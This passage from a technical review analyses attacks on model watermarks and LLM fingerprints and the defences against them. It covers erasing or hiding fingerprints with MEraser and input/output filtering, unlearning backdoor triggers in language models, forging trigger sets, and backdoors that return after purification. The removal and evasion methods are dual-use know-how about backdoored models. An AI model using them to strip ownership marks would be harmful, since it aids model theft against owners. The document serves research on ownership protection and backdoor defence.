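The results for HashChain may differ because the fingerprint was planted differently. Fu and colleagues trained all the weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to plant both HashChain and UTF. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* had already reported that later fine-tuning erases fingerprints more easily when they are planted with LoRA. The Instructional fingerprint that Zhang and colleagues tested came from full training, so its greater robustness may owe less to its prompt design than it seems.

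### An eraser for more than one model

Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid repeating the first step for every stolen model. They trained a LoRA adapter on mismatched examples using a base model without a fingerprint, then added the adapter to fingerprinted versions of that model. The adapter reduced fingerprint retention to 0% in most cases, but 37.5% of one UTF fingerprint survived.

This takes little work once the adapter exists, but the thief needs the clean base model. In the experiments, the fingerprinted models were that base model plus a fingerprint, so a thief could have used the base model instead. The adapter would be more useful against a public model that an owner had improved with private data and then fingerprinted. It would then have to erase the fingerprint without damaging the improvements, which the experiments don't test.

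### Learning to ignore an unknown trigger

MEraser disrupts the model's replies in general. A thief could instead plant a new trigger, train the model to ignore it and hope that the model also learns to ignore the owner's trigger. Adi and colleagues found that planting a second set of triggers didn't remove the first, but they didn't then train the model to ignore the second set.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning one trigger can suppress others. The six models studied were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 and Gaperon with 1 and 8 billion each. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The eight backdoors made a model switch to French or German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write in upper or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences.

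To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text and inserted the known trigger into 1% of the samples, leaving the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there. Twenty steps of 1,024 sequences each were enough, or about 20,000 sequences, of which about 200 contained the trigger. The same training without any triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results.

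In the larger Llama model, unlearning the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one. In the larger Gaperon model, whose French and German backdoors came from its original training, unlearning either of those triggers also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later. The effect on other backdoors grew with the learning rate and with the share of samples that contained the known trigger.

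To explain which removals carry over, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each part of the network changed on inputs containing a given trigger. Let $\bar d_b$ be the list of average changes after unlearning trigger $b$ directly, and $\bar d_{b'}$ the list after unlearning a different trigger $b'$, both measured on inputs with trigger $b$. Their distance is

$$\text{CASD} = \lVert \bar d_{b'} - \bar d_b \rVert_1.$$

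A backdoor usually kept working until this distance fell below some threshold, and then failed quickly. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate was about 0.7 in the Gaperon models and about 0.9 in the others. The distance helps explain the effect, but a thief can't use it to predict the effect because computing $\bar d_b$ requires the trigger, which the thief doesn't know.

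The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception, staying almost fully active in every model family after the other kinds of trigger were unlearned. Unlearning one of the two didn't reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues tested no ownership fingerprints, but the backdoors that resisted removal are the ones most like Instructional Fingerprinting, which also uses a fixed reply.

The similarity between the triggers may also have helped, since a model could learn to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a sentence. When the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji trigger. They acknowledge that triggers of other lengths and forms may behave differently.

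Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, turn the idea into a complete defence. They plant known backdoors in a suspect model, which draws the internal representations of known and unknown backdoors together, then fine-tune it to give normal answers. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, with accuracy within 0.5% of the original. If this also works on fixed replies to strange prompts, it would give thieves an alternative to MEraser. (A low success rate for the original output can mislead, because some unlearning methods merely move a trigger's effect to another class, as *Don't Shift the Trigger* reports.)

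### Fingerprints built to last

One way to resist removal is to plant so many fingerprints that some survive. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes putting 24,576 into a Llama model with eight billion parameters without much loss of ability. The prompts are ordinary questions. To choose each reply, the owner skips the model's most likely next tokens, which together make up 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. Such a reply is unusual but sensible, so the model needs little change to learn it.

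After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, more than 60% of 8,192 such fingerprints remained. With 1,024 fingerprints the figure was 77%, compared with 9% for ordinary questions paired with random replies. An unmarked model would match a reply at most a third of the time on average, because the owner's choice among three tokens is secret. With $M$ fingerprints, a choice among $k$ tokens and a threshold of $m$ matches, the chance of a false accusation is at most

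$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\Big(m - \frac{M}{k}\Big)^2\right).$$

For six matches out of ten, the bound is 24%, which proves nothing. For matches on 60% of 8,192 fingerprints, it is below $10^{-500}$, and even at 40% it is below $10^{-31}$. A thief would therefore have to remove most of the 8,192 fingerprints, whereas removing half of a small set might be enough. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tried MEraser on this scheme.

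Using many fingerprints also helps against thieves who compare differently fingerprinted copies of a model and refuse to answer wherever the copies disagree. The owner can put each fingerprint in a random subset of the copies, so that all the thieves' copies share some fingerprints. In simulations with three cooperating thieves, the owner almost always identified at least one thief once there were more than about 2,000 fingerprints in total.

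Other recent fingerprints take different forms. *CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation, and its tests include merging, pruning and fine-tuning on 6,000 to 52,000 examples. *ForgetMark* (2026) makes the model unlearn selected answers and uses the resulting gaps as the fingerprint, which withstood merging and moderate fine-tuning. However, routine fine-tuning is a fairly weak test, since Instructional Fingerprinting also passed it and MEraser later removed that fingerprint.

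A thief who only offers the model as a service doesn't need to remove the fingerprint. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) tests ten schemes against a host that filters inputs and outputs. Fingerprinted models tend to assign unusually high probability to the preset reply. When the host detects this at the start of an answer, it can block the most likely token and its close variants. If the secret prompts are gibberish, the host can refuse to answer them.

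The best attack hid every fingerprint in eight of the ten schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting and the many-fingerprint scheme. For these two, it reduced the model's performance by less than 5%. The owner can't easily fix this by training the fingerprint less, because fine-tuning erases fingerprints with lower confidence more easily.

In the scheme that best resisted the attack, the owner trains the model to favour a secret set of words when writing about a particular subject, such as health, instead of giving a fixed reply, and then tests the text statistically. The attack hid this signal in 65% of answers and reduced the model's performance by 8%. The other 35% still passed a test that unmarked text should pass only 1% of the time, so an owner who asked a hundred questions would have strong evidence.

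*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes a scheme of this kind that also survived paraphrasing and fine-tuning on French conversations, which the researchers chose to be especially hard for it. Instructional Fingerprinting kept at most 40% after the same fine-tuning. Another scheme, labelled SF and probably the many-fingerprint scheme, kept none, so its good results on Alpaca may not hold for other training data.

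## How anyone can tell that the watermark is gone

Researchers use "removed" for different results. Chen and colleagues accepted up to 20% watermark retention on CIFAR-10, while Aiken and colleagues wanted retention below the rate for an unmarked model. "Removed" can mean that the owner's check fails, that the model gives the preset labels no more often than an unmarked model would, or that nothing of the backdoor remains in the weights. A model can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a host who stops the triggers from reaching a stolen model makes the owner's check fail but leaves the watermark intact.

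### Between a failed check and full removal

Shafieinejad and colleagues define both a failed check and full removal with formulas. Let $T$ be the trigger set, $T_L(x)$ the preset label of trigger $x$, $|L|$ the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated share of errors. The owner's check on a model $M$ succeeds if

$$\sum_{x \in T} I\big[\text{Classify}(M,x) \neq T_L(x)\big] - \frac{|T|}{|L|} \le \varepsilon |T|.$$

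Here $I$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the triggers that miss their preset label. Full removal requires the attacker's model $\tilde M$ to be about as accurate as the watermarked one and to satisfy

$$\sum_{x \in T} I\big[\text{Classify}(\tilde M,x) = T_L(x)\big] - \frac{|T|}{|L|} \le \varepsilon |T|,$$

where the sum now counts matches.

With 100 triggers, ten classes and a tolerance of 5%, the check allows 15 misses, so the owner needs at least 85 matches. The watermark counts as fully removed only if the model has at most 15 matches. A model with 16 to 84 matches fails the check but has lost only part of its watermark.

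Both formulas subtract ten, the number of matches that an unmarked model should get by luck. This makes sense in the second formula. The first formula subtracts the ten from the number of misses, so a marked model is allowed to miss 15 triggers instead of five. This makes the check more lenient, when lucky matches are a reason to make it stricter.

An owner whose check fails may still have good evidence. In Shafieinejad and colleagues' own black-box attack, 20% of the abstract-image watermark survived on CIFAR-10, which isn't full removal at a tolerance of 5%. If the preset labels are random and the model's answers are independent guesses, the chance of 20 or more matches in 100 is

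$$\sum_{k=20}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{100-k} \approx 0.002.$$

The chance of getting 16 or more matches by luck is about 4%, and the chance of getting 30 or more is about one in 40 million. A model with 30 matches falls far short of the 85 needed to pass the check, but few people would attribute that result to luck.

### When an innocent model matches the triggers

This calculation fails when all the triggers have the same label. At one point in its training, Aiken and colleagues' unmarked CIFAR-10 network classified 52% of handwritten 1s as airplanes, the watermark's preset label. The formula above gives a chance of less than one in $10^{25}$ for 52 matches in 100.

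It is a mistake to treat a network's answers to the triggers as independent, because a network tends to put unfamiliar images of one kind into the same few classes. Its answer to one handwritten 1 largely predicts its answer to the next, so a hundred such triggers may provide little more evidence than a handful. When Aiken and colleagues showed pictures of the letter "m" to a laundered digit classifier, it classified 45% as 8, 25% as 9 and 16% as 0, the preset label.

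The share also rose and fell throughout training and never settled. Aiken and colleagues therefore argue that an owner can prove nothing unless retention exceeds the highest rate that a clean model reaches at any point in training. This standard favors the thief. The 52% comes from an example network that they trained without the usual image variations and that stayed below 90% accuracy. An owner could reasonably ask for a comparison with several finished models of similar accuracy.

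*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly a network's predictions can be spread across classes. Given ten million random inputs, a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 99.6% of them to one class and none to five of the ten classes. A similar network trained on CIFAR-100 assigned 94.3% of the inputs to one class and none to 49 of the others.

Suppose an owner used pure noise as triggers and gave them all one label. If that label happened to be the favourite class, an unmarked model would match nearly every trigger. If it was one of the five unused classes, even a few matches would be strong evidence. (In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the noise lies on top of photographs, so these numbers don't carry over directly.)

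An unmarked model's uneven predictions help the owner when the preset labels are spread over all the classes. If ten of the 100 preset labels are the class the model predicts most often, it matches those ten and almost no others, so the number of matches is nearly always close to ten. The table compares Choi and colleagues' estimates with the simple calculation, which treats every class as equally likely.

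| Matches out of 100 | Chance if all classes are equally likely | Chance for the real network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 55% | 84% |
| 11 or more | 42% | 16% |
| 12 or more | 30% | 0.15% |
| 13 or more | 20% | 0.00004% |
| 14 or more | 12% | about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |

Fourteen matches are no evidence of ownership under the simple calculation, but they are enough to prove it under Choi and colleagues' calculation, even with an allowed error of one in ten million. Yet the same 14 matches would count as full removal under Shafieinejad and colleagues' formula.

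The estimate requires a probability for every class, including those the model never predicted for any of the ten million inputs. Choi and colleagues fed in more random inputs until the model predicted one of these unused classes, and repeated this 50 times. For CIFAR-100, it took 11,531,629 further inputs on average, which gives the 49 unused classes a combined probability of about $8.7 \times 10^{-8}$. A thief's web service might not answer that many queries, although a few thousand would be enough to find the class the model predicts most often.

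The more common method is to test random trigger sets on a few dozen unmarked models, fit a normal distribution to the number of matches and choose a cut-off. Choi and colleagues used 30 models for the older schemes in their comparison, and they point out that this is too few to support a very small error rate. Even two models with the same architecture differ in which classes they predict most often.

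The choice of cut-off can decide whether an attack counts as a success. In Choi and colleagues' tests, transfer learning was the only attack that removed their own watermark. The remaining trace of the watermark would occur by chance 1.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on CIFAR-100, both above their 1% cut-off. A judge with other reasons to suspect theft might still accept the 1.2% result as evidence.

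### Knowing when to stop

A thief without the triggers can't measure retention, but some researchers use it to guide an attack as well as to evaluate it. In Shafieinejad and colleagues' white-box attack, the first phase stops based on retention, with a baseline of 10%. The stopping rule has a different setting for abstract images, so an attacker using it would have to know what kind of trigger the owner chose.

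The results therefore show what the attack achieves when it stops at nearly the best moment. A real thief has to guess when to stop. Stopping too early leaves some of the watermark, and stopping too late reduces accuracy. For a thief with plenty of unlabelled images, stopping too late is probably less harmful, because the second phase of the attack restores accuracy. A thief with only a few hundred images can't rely on that recovery.

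The obvious substitutes for the triggers are unreliable. A rebuilt trigger can stop working long before the real one does, as Wang and colleagues found when they pruned a face recogniser. A thief could also plant a watermark of their own in the stolen model and clean the model until that one disappears, but much of the owner's watermark would probably still be working. When Adi and colleagues planted a second trigger set and retrained the network, the newer set faded first.

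### A detector for watermarked models

Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest a different substitute, a classifier that examines a network and decides whether it contains a watermark. They describe it as a way to find marked models and also to confirm that removal has worked, so that the thief knows when to stop. The attacker builds it as follows:

1. The attacker picks a task similar to the stolen model's and trains ten networks with a watermark and ten without.
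2. The attacker runs 10,000 ordinary test images through each network and records the signals in its last convolutional layer.
3. The attacker groups these signals by class and draws random samples of 100 from each group, ten times over. This gives 100 samples per network and 2,000 in total.
4. The attacker trains a classifier to tell samples from marked networks apart from samples from unmarked ones.

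The method never uses the owner's triggers. It relies on the idea that memorising a trigger set slightly changes how a network processes ordinary images.

The researchers tested the detector on abstract-image watermarks. They trained it on networks for one dataset and applied it to networks for another, using CIFAR-10 and ten groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Its accuracy averaged 74% and ranged from 60% to 87% across pairs of datasets. This is better than guessing, which would give 50%, but well short of their claim that the detector "fully distinguishes" marked networks from unmarked ones.

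The detector is also too weak to determine when to stop trying to remove the watermark. Suppose it is right 74% of the time for both marked and unmarked models, and a removal attempt has a 50% chance of success. A negative result after the attempt still leaves a 26% chance that the watermark remains. Running the detector again on the same model may not help much, because it would probably make the same mistake.

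A more basic problem is that the reported tests compare fully marked networks with networks that never had a watermark. An attacker needs to test a network that had one and has been through a removal attack. The attack changes the signals in the last layer, and the detector wasn't trained on networks like that. It could easily mistake damage for a watermark, or miss a watermark that still works on half its triggers. To make the detector useful, the attacker would have to train it on partly cleaned networks with known retention, and the published experiments don't show how well that would work. The 2,000 samples also come from only 20 networks, so the classifier has few independent examples to learn from.

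### Blocking the triggers instead of removing the watermark

A host can filter an image classifier's inputs, much as it can a language model's. In an early proposal by Hitaj and Mancini, a second network checks each query and returns a random class if it detects a likely trigger. Shafieinejad and colleagues object that this won't work if the triggers resemble ordinary inputs.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, distort every input so that the host doesn't need to recognise triggers. They reason that a network has only memorised its triggers, so a small distortion should cause more errors on triggers than on ordinary images. The host enlarges each 32-by-32 image to 160 by 160 and smooths pixels along randomly chosen rows and columns. It then shifts and warps the image by up to 15 pixels (three at the original size) and shrinks it back.

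Because the model loses some accuracy on distorted images, Guo and colleagues also fine-tune it on 25,000 distorted, unlabelled images, using labels from the stolen model. The table shows watermark retention on CIFAR-10 when those images come from CIFAR-100. All the watermarks started at 100%, and clean accuracy started at 92% to 94%.

| Trigger | Fine-tuning only | Distortion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
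| White patch or similar | 59% | 9% | 3% |
| Printed word | 79% | 11% | 6% |
| Unrelated images | 71% | 6% | 8% |
| Slightly perturbed images | 97% | 43% | 47% |
| Clean accuracy | 89–91% | 82–85% | 87–89% |

Guo and colleagues set the owner's threshold at 20% for the first three kinds of trigger and at 60% for slightly perturbed images, so distortion alone defeats all four checks. They call this a watermark removal attack, but the model's weights are unchanged in the "distortion only" column, and the same model would still show 100% retention on the original triggers.

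The last column is harder to interpret. The fine-tuning changed the weights, but Guo and colleagues measured retention only on distorted triggers. Ordinary fine-tuning left most of the watermark in place, so much of it may remain here too. Testing the fine-tuned model on undistorted triggers would have shown how much remained.

Milder filters don't seem to work as well. Choi and colleagues tried denoising, JPEG compression, blurring and coarser colours against five watermarks, and none defeated a watermark while keeping 90% of the model's accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested filters that other researchers had designed against adversarial examples. Several hid the unrelated-image watermark, but they reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 47% and 66%.

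An owner can prepare for distortion by training the model on distorted copies of the triggers. When Guo and colleagues trained with the same distortions as their attack, 99% to 100% of every CIFAR-10 watermark survived it. Training on rotated copies preserved only 15% of the printed-word watermark and 23% of the patch. The defence therefore works best if the owner can guess which distortions the thief will use, and a thief who knew about it could switch to others. Guo and colleagues leave testing this to later work.

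*BlockDoor* (Puah, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate filter to recognise each of three kinds of trigger. The thief has a third of the owner's training images.

For triggers with adversarial noise, a network flags suspicious images and an autoencoder tries to restore the originals. For triggers that are unrelated images, a network flags anything that doesn't look like training data, and the host answers with a random label. Triggers that are ordinary images with random labels don't look suspicious, so the thief builds another classifier to work out their correct labels. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

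| Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Retention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise | 84.87% | 84.75% | 12% |
| Unrelated images, filter trained on similar ones | 85.94% | 79.83% | 12% |
| Unrelated images, filter not trained on similar ones | 85.94% | 77.88% | 83% |
| Ordinary images with random labels | 85.33% | 64.45% | 2% |

Puah and colleagues conclude that the filters work without compromising the model's function, but that holds only for the first row. Against unrelated images, the thief needs examples that resemble the secret triggers, and without them most of the watermark gets through. Against random labels, accuracy drops by 21 points. A version trained on another dataset reached 71.11%, with 7% retention. At that level, the service often seems to be returning answers from the thief's own classifier. A thief with a third of the training data could probably do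 as well without the stolen model.

The researchers also tested each filter against the kind of trigger it was built for. A thief who doesn't know the kind would have to run all three filters at once, and every customer would get the accuracy losses of the worst filter.

Puah and colleagues write that the filters "erase some watermark signature" without modifying the model. Because the model is unchanged, the watermark still works fully in any copy the thief sells, and the owner can find it once the buyer runs the model without the filters. An owner who persuades a court to order the thief to hand over the weights can run the original check and expect a score of 100%. Blocking is therefore enough only for a thief who offers the model's answers and never passes on the model itself.

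### When a different abnormal answer counts as success

A low match rate can be misleading even when nobody is blocking the triggers. The usual attack success rate counts only one output, so a backdoor that starts producing a slightly different output appears to have been removed.

A 2026 reanalysis examined two methods from the paper *Backdoor Attribution* that try to suppress a backdoor in a language model. One switches off the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. The other builds a "backdoor vector" from the activity of those heads and subtracts it from one of the model's layers. The reanalysis used Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models with seven to eight billion parameters, trained to refuse with one exact sentence whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024".

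The standard measure checked whether that exact sentence appeared. The reanalysis instead sorted the answers to 256 triggered prompts into good, strange, wrong and refused, using another language model as the judge. A check against 280 hand-labelled answers put the judge's accuracy at about 95%, close to the human's. If $G$ is the share of good answers after removal and $G_0$ is the share one would expect without a trigger, the behavioural attack success rate is

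$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{G}{G_0}.$$

The behavioural rate is zero if the trigger no longer affects the quality of the answers. Subtracting the vector from Llama 2 gave 30.47% good answers, compared with an expected 65.63%, so the rate was still 53.6%. Qwen2.5 gave 20.70% good answers, compared with an expected 73.83%, so its rate was 72.0%.

| Method and model | Success by exact sentence | Success by behaviour |
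|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a vector, Llama 2 | 95% | 46% |
| Subtracting a vector, Qwen2.5 | 75% | 28% |
| Switching off heads, Llama 2 | 30% | 1% |

Much of the apparent success came from small changes in wording. In one Llama 2 test, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that", without the "I am" required for an exact match.

The drop from 95% to 46% understates the problem. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama 2 scored highest on the exact-sentence measure, but the 46% comes from layer 11, which gave the most good answers, about ten times as many as layer 20. A researcher who chose the layer using the exact-sentence measure would therefore have had a real success rate of only about 5%.

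Switching off heads also made the model start refusing harmless requests that didn't contain the trigger. In both models, this damage began no later than any improvement on triggered prompts. These results cover one backdoor in two fairly small models, so other methods may do better. But they are a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate reported without examples of the model's new answers.

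Whether an ownership watermark is gone depends on who is asking. For a thief who only wants to fail an exact-match check, a slightly different refusal is enough. But an owner who sees the same odd refusal after nearly every secret prompt still has evidence, provided that unmarked models don't react in the same way. The owner should set any rule broader than an exact match before testing, as with the second label in Xiao and colleagues' scheme.

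An owner whose trigger is a pattern could also send the model each input with and without the pattern. If the pattern changes the answers more than it would in an unmarked model, part of the backdoor remains. Even identical answers wouldn't prove that the backdoor is gone, since a little retraining might bring it back.

### Forged triggers

Someone who never planted a watermark can also produce a high match rate, which we have treated so far as evidence for the owner. An adversarial example is an image with small, carefully chosen changes that make a network misclassify it. Anyone with the weights can make a hundred of these, record the network's wrong labels and present them as a trigger set.

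Aiken and colleagues forged a trigger for a stolen CIFAR-10 network by altering a picture of a frog with the word "evil" on it until the network classified it as a cat. The laundered copy made the same mistake, although the picture hadn't been adjusted for it. That copy retained 1.5% of the real watermark. In a dispute, the thief could therefore show working triggers for both models, while the true owner's triggers worked only on the original. Aiken and colleagues add that the thief can include some triggers that fail, to reach whatever match rate looks believable.

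Choi and colleagues tested a general version of the attack. The forger assigns random labels to some pictures, then adds noise to the pictures and adjusts it until the model outputs those labels. The attack worked against the Adi scheme and all three of Zhang and colleagues' schemes, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Adi and colleagues' commitments, published in advance, help against a forger of this kind. But *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes a forger who doesn't need the other party's model. The accuser trains a model on similar data and makes adversarial examples that also fool other models trained for the same task. Those examples then pass verification on a model that someone else trained independently. An accuser could register such triggers in advance and wait for a suitable victim, so an early date alone doesn't prove ownership. The judge would also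 have to try the triggers on several unrelated models. If those models match too, the triggers exploit a weakness common to such models, and a match isn't evidence of copying.

Choi and colleagues' own remedy restricts which triggers an owner may use. The owner picks a secret key $K$ and applies a one-way function $F$ again and again:

$$B_L = F(K), \qquad B_{i-1} = F(B_i).$$

The results $B_1, \dots, B_L$ look like random noise and serve as the triggers. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, such as a hash of their name, written as a list of class numbers. A forger can adjust the noise until the model gives the right labels, but the adjusted images no longer form a chain. Finding a key that produces them would require inverting $F$, which isn't feasible. The chain also lets the owner reveal triggers in stages, since someone who knows $B_1$ to $B_{20}$ can't work out $B_{21}$.

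The forger can still try keys at random, and the threshold of 14 matches is weaker than it looks because Choi and colleagues assumed that the favourite class appears ten times among the 100 labels. About one random list in eight contains that class 14 times or more. With such a list, almost any key would produce 14 matches on an unmarked model, because the network puts nearly all noise in that class. A forger could get such a list by trying a few spellings of their name. The judge can prevent this by using Choi and colleagues' general formula to calculate the threshold from the labels the claimant presents.

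## Watermarks and backdoors that come back after removal

After a removal attack, watermark retention can rise again if someone trains the model further, sometimes even when the new training data contain no triggers. How easily this happens depends partly on how far the attack moved the weights.

Gan et al. and Ngo et al. studied ownership watermarks, but most other research on backdoors that return after removal uses malicious ones. Attackers plant these in much the same way as owners plant watermarks. However, the malicious backdoors in these experiments are all triggered by patterns or distortions that work on many images, not by a list of unrelated pictures like the Adi trigger set.

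### Watermark-free models nearby

Gan, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023), mapped the surroundings of a watermarked network in weight space, where each point is one possible setting of all the weights. They measured distance relative to the size of the weights:

$$d = \frac{\lVert \theta - \theta_w \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta_w \rVert_2},$$

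where $\theta_w$ is the watermarked network. Fine-tuning on clean images moved the network by 0.14, which reduced watermark retention to a low value and preserved accuracy. In another direction, retention fell almost to zero within a distance of only 0.03.

The shorter route follows the gradient of the loss on the triggers, so a thief without the triggers has to take a longer one. Still, the map helps explain why such different attacks succeed. Many accurate networks without the watermark lie close to the original, and an attack only has to reach one of them. The short distances may also help the owner, because a network that has moved only a little may need only a small change to regain its watermark.

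### Repairing the neighbours during training

Gan and colleagues' remedy is to make nearby networks carry the watermark too. They call it adversarial parametric perturbation (APP). While training the network, the owner minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, D_{\text{train}}) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon \lVert\theta\rVert_2} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta, D_{\text{wm}}).$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss on the triggers that a small change $\delta$ to the weights can cause. Finding it exactly isn't feasible, so the owner approximates it by taking one step of length $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ in the direction that damages the watermark most. The owner then computes the gradient that would repair the watermark at that point and applies it to the original weights. On CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ was 0.02.

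The first version didn't help because batch normalization rescaled the triggers using the statistics of a batch that contained only triggers, whereas a thief fine-tunes with ordinary images. Gan and colleagues therefore normalized the triggers with statistics from an ordinary batch. This change reduced the average drop in retention of a "TEST" watermark across six removal attacks from 63 percentage points to 10.

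The table shows retention on CIFAR-10 after three of the attacks and the average over all six. Each cell lists ordinary embedding first and APP second.

| Trigger | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Laundering | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 57%, 97% | 75%, 98% | 21%, 69% | 40%, 90% |
| Noise | 28%, 67% | 28%, 76% | 1%, 3% | 14%, 54% |
| Unrelated images | 19%, 96% | 25%, 95% | 67%, 94% | 24%, 94% |

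The fine-tuning attack was strong, using 20% of the training data and starting at a learning rate of 0.05, much as REFIT does. APP lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by one to three points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. APP didn't protect the noise watermark from laundering, and on the ImageNet subset Fine-Pruning left only 21% of the content watermark.

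APP's success against fine-tuning is a little surprising, because the owner repairs networks only within a distance of 0.02, while fine-tuning had moved the ordinary watermarked network by 0.14. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a thief only has to preserve accuracy and needn't stay within any fixed distance. They regard protection against small changes as a first requirement for a robust watermark, which fairly describes what the method guarantees.

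Ngo and colleagues later fine-tuned models watermarked with APP and four other schemes. Retention fell for all five, and no scheme was consistently the best.

### Restoring a watermark with ordinary images

Ngo and colleagues then tested whether an owner could restore a weakened watermark by retraining the suspect model on the owner's original training images, with the correct labels and no triggers. Retraining on the triggers would prove nothing, because it would plant the watermark in any network.

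They split CIFAR-10 between an owner, who trained on about 35,000 images, and a thief, who fine-tuned on about 15,000 others. The experiment ran as follows:

1. The owner trained a network with 200 triggers, using one of five schemes. These were the Adi scheme, EWE, APP, the certified watermark by Bansal and colleagues, and ROWBACK, which makes its triggers from adversarial examples and spreads the watermark over all the layers.
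2. The thief fine-tuned the network for 50 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001.
3. The owner retrained it for 30 passes on the original images, at a rate of 0.0001 or 0.0002.

The researchers tested the schemes with four kinds of trigger on ResNet-18. They also tested the Adi, certified and APP schemes on a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They report their main results as curves, so the table describes them in words.

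| Trigger | After fine-tuning at 0.0001 | After fine-tuning at the higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Retention recovered, in some cases to 100% | No clear trend |
| Adversarial noise | Retention recovered | Sometimes recovered at 0.0005 |
| Unrelated images (house numbers) | Retention recovered | Rose on ResNet-18 but swung between high and low |
| Printed text | Little recovery, and sometimes a further fall | Little recovery, and sometimes a further fall |

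Training on the thief's images weakens the watermark and training on the owner's images restores it, even though both sets come from the same dataset. Ngo and colleagues explain this with the shape of the loss. The original training brought the weights to a point where the loss is low on both the owner's images and the triggers. This point sits in a basin, a region from which training leads back down to it. Gentle fine-tuning moves the weights up the side of the basin but not out of it. When the owner trains on the original images again, the weights move back towards the low point, where the watermark works.

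Their plots of the weights' path fit this account. In most cases, the path turned sharply when retraining began and headed towards a lower loss on the triggers. But each plot reduces millions of weights to two dimensions, and the researchers say it places the earlier points on the path less accurately.

Another result gives the explanation some more support. Mixing the owner's images into the thief's fine-tuning data from the start helped ResNet-18 keep more of its noise and unrelated-image watermarks, and it helped EWE with every kind of trigger. On the vision transformer, mixing didn't help, and some watermarks faded faster than without it.

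### When restoration fails

Restoration works best when the trigger images are unrelated to the ordinary ones and worst when they are photographs with text printed on them. Ngo and colleagues suggest that unrelated images share few features with ordinary ones, so fine-tuning barely disturbs the network's ability to recognise them. A photograph with a word printed on it is still mostly an ordinary photograph, so training on other photographs, whether the thief's or the owner's, teaches the network to give it the correct label instead of the watermark's.

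Restoration also becomes unreliable when the thief fine-tunes at a higher learning rate, which moves the weights further. Ngo and colleagues did not test REFIT, so an owner can't tell from their results whether a watermark could return after the strongest fine-tuning attacks.

Restoration fails after model extraction. For this test, the thief had the owner's training images and labeled each one with the watermarked model's top class. The ResNet-18 copies trained on these labels kept none of the noise watermark under four of the five schemes and 65.5% under EWE. They kept between 18% and 69% of the unrelated-image watermark. Retraining the copies on the owner's images with the true labels didn't raise any of these figures. A copy starts from random weights, so it was probably never in the original model's basin. A thief who trains a replacement therefore has less reason to fear restoration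 than one who fine-tunes the stolen weights.

Ngo and colleagues argue that a rise in retention during retraining is good evidence of ownership, since only a previously watermarked model would show it. That is plausible, but they don't report retraining an unmarked model for comparison. The comparison matters most where retention fluctuates, because an owner who watches 30 passes and reports the highest value gets 30 chances of a lucky match. It would also help to retrain the fine-tuned model on fresh images at the same low rate. If retention rose just as much, the rise would not depend on the original images.

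The owner also faces the practical problem of getting the suspect model retrained. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the service hosting it might let customers fine-tune it, or that an impartial third party could retrain it. A thief who only lets users query the model would have to be compelled to cooperate.

### Retraining with a few triggers

The usual test for malicious backdoors is harsher. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) planted four backdoors in image classifiers, purified the classifiers with existing defences, and then retrained them on data that included a few triggered images, a step they call retuning. On CIFAR-10, retuning meant five passes over 1,000 images, of which one to ten carried the trigger and the attacker's label.

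The table gives average attack success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the original training data poisoned. ANP prunes neurons that react strongly to small changes in the weights. FST is feature shift tuning, and the WRK attack takes its changes to the last layer from this method. BTI rebuilds the trigger and unlearns it.

| Model | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
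| Purified with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |

Across their wider set of tests, Min and colleagues report that most purified models relearned the backdoor very quickly, with an average recovery to about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. But on a larger network, two of the backdoors returned to only 18% and 24% after a defence called I-BAU. When the attacker had poisoned just 1% of the training data, a backdoor that used a faint overlay stayed below 1% after ANP.

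### What the two controls rule out

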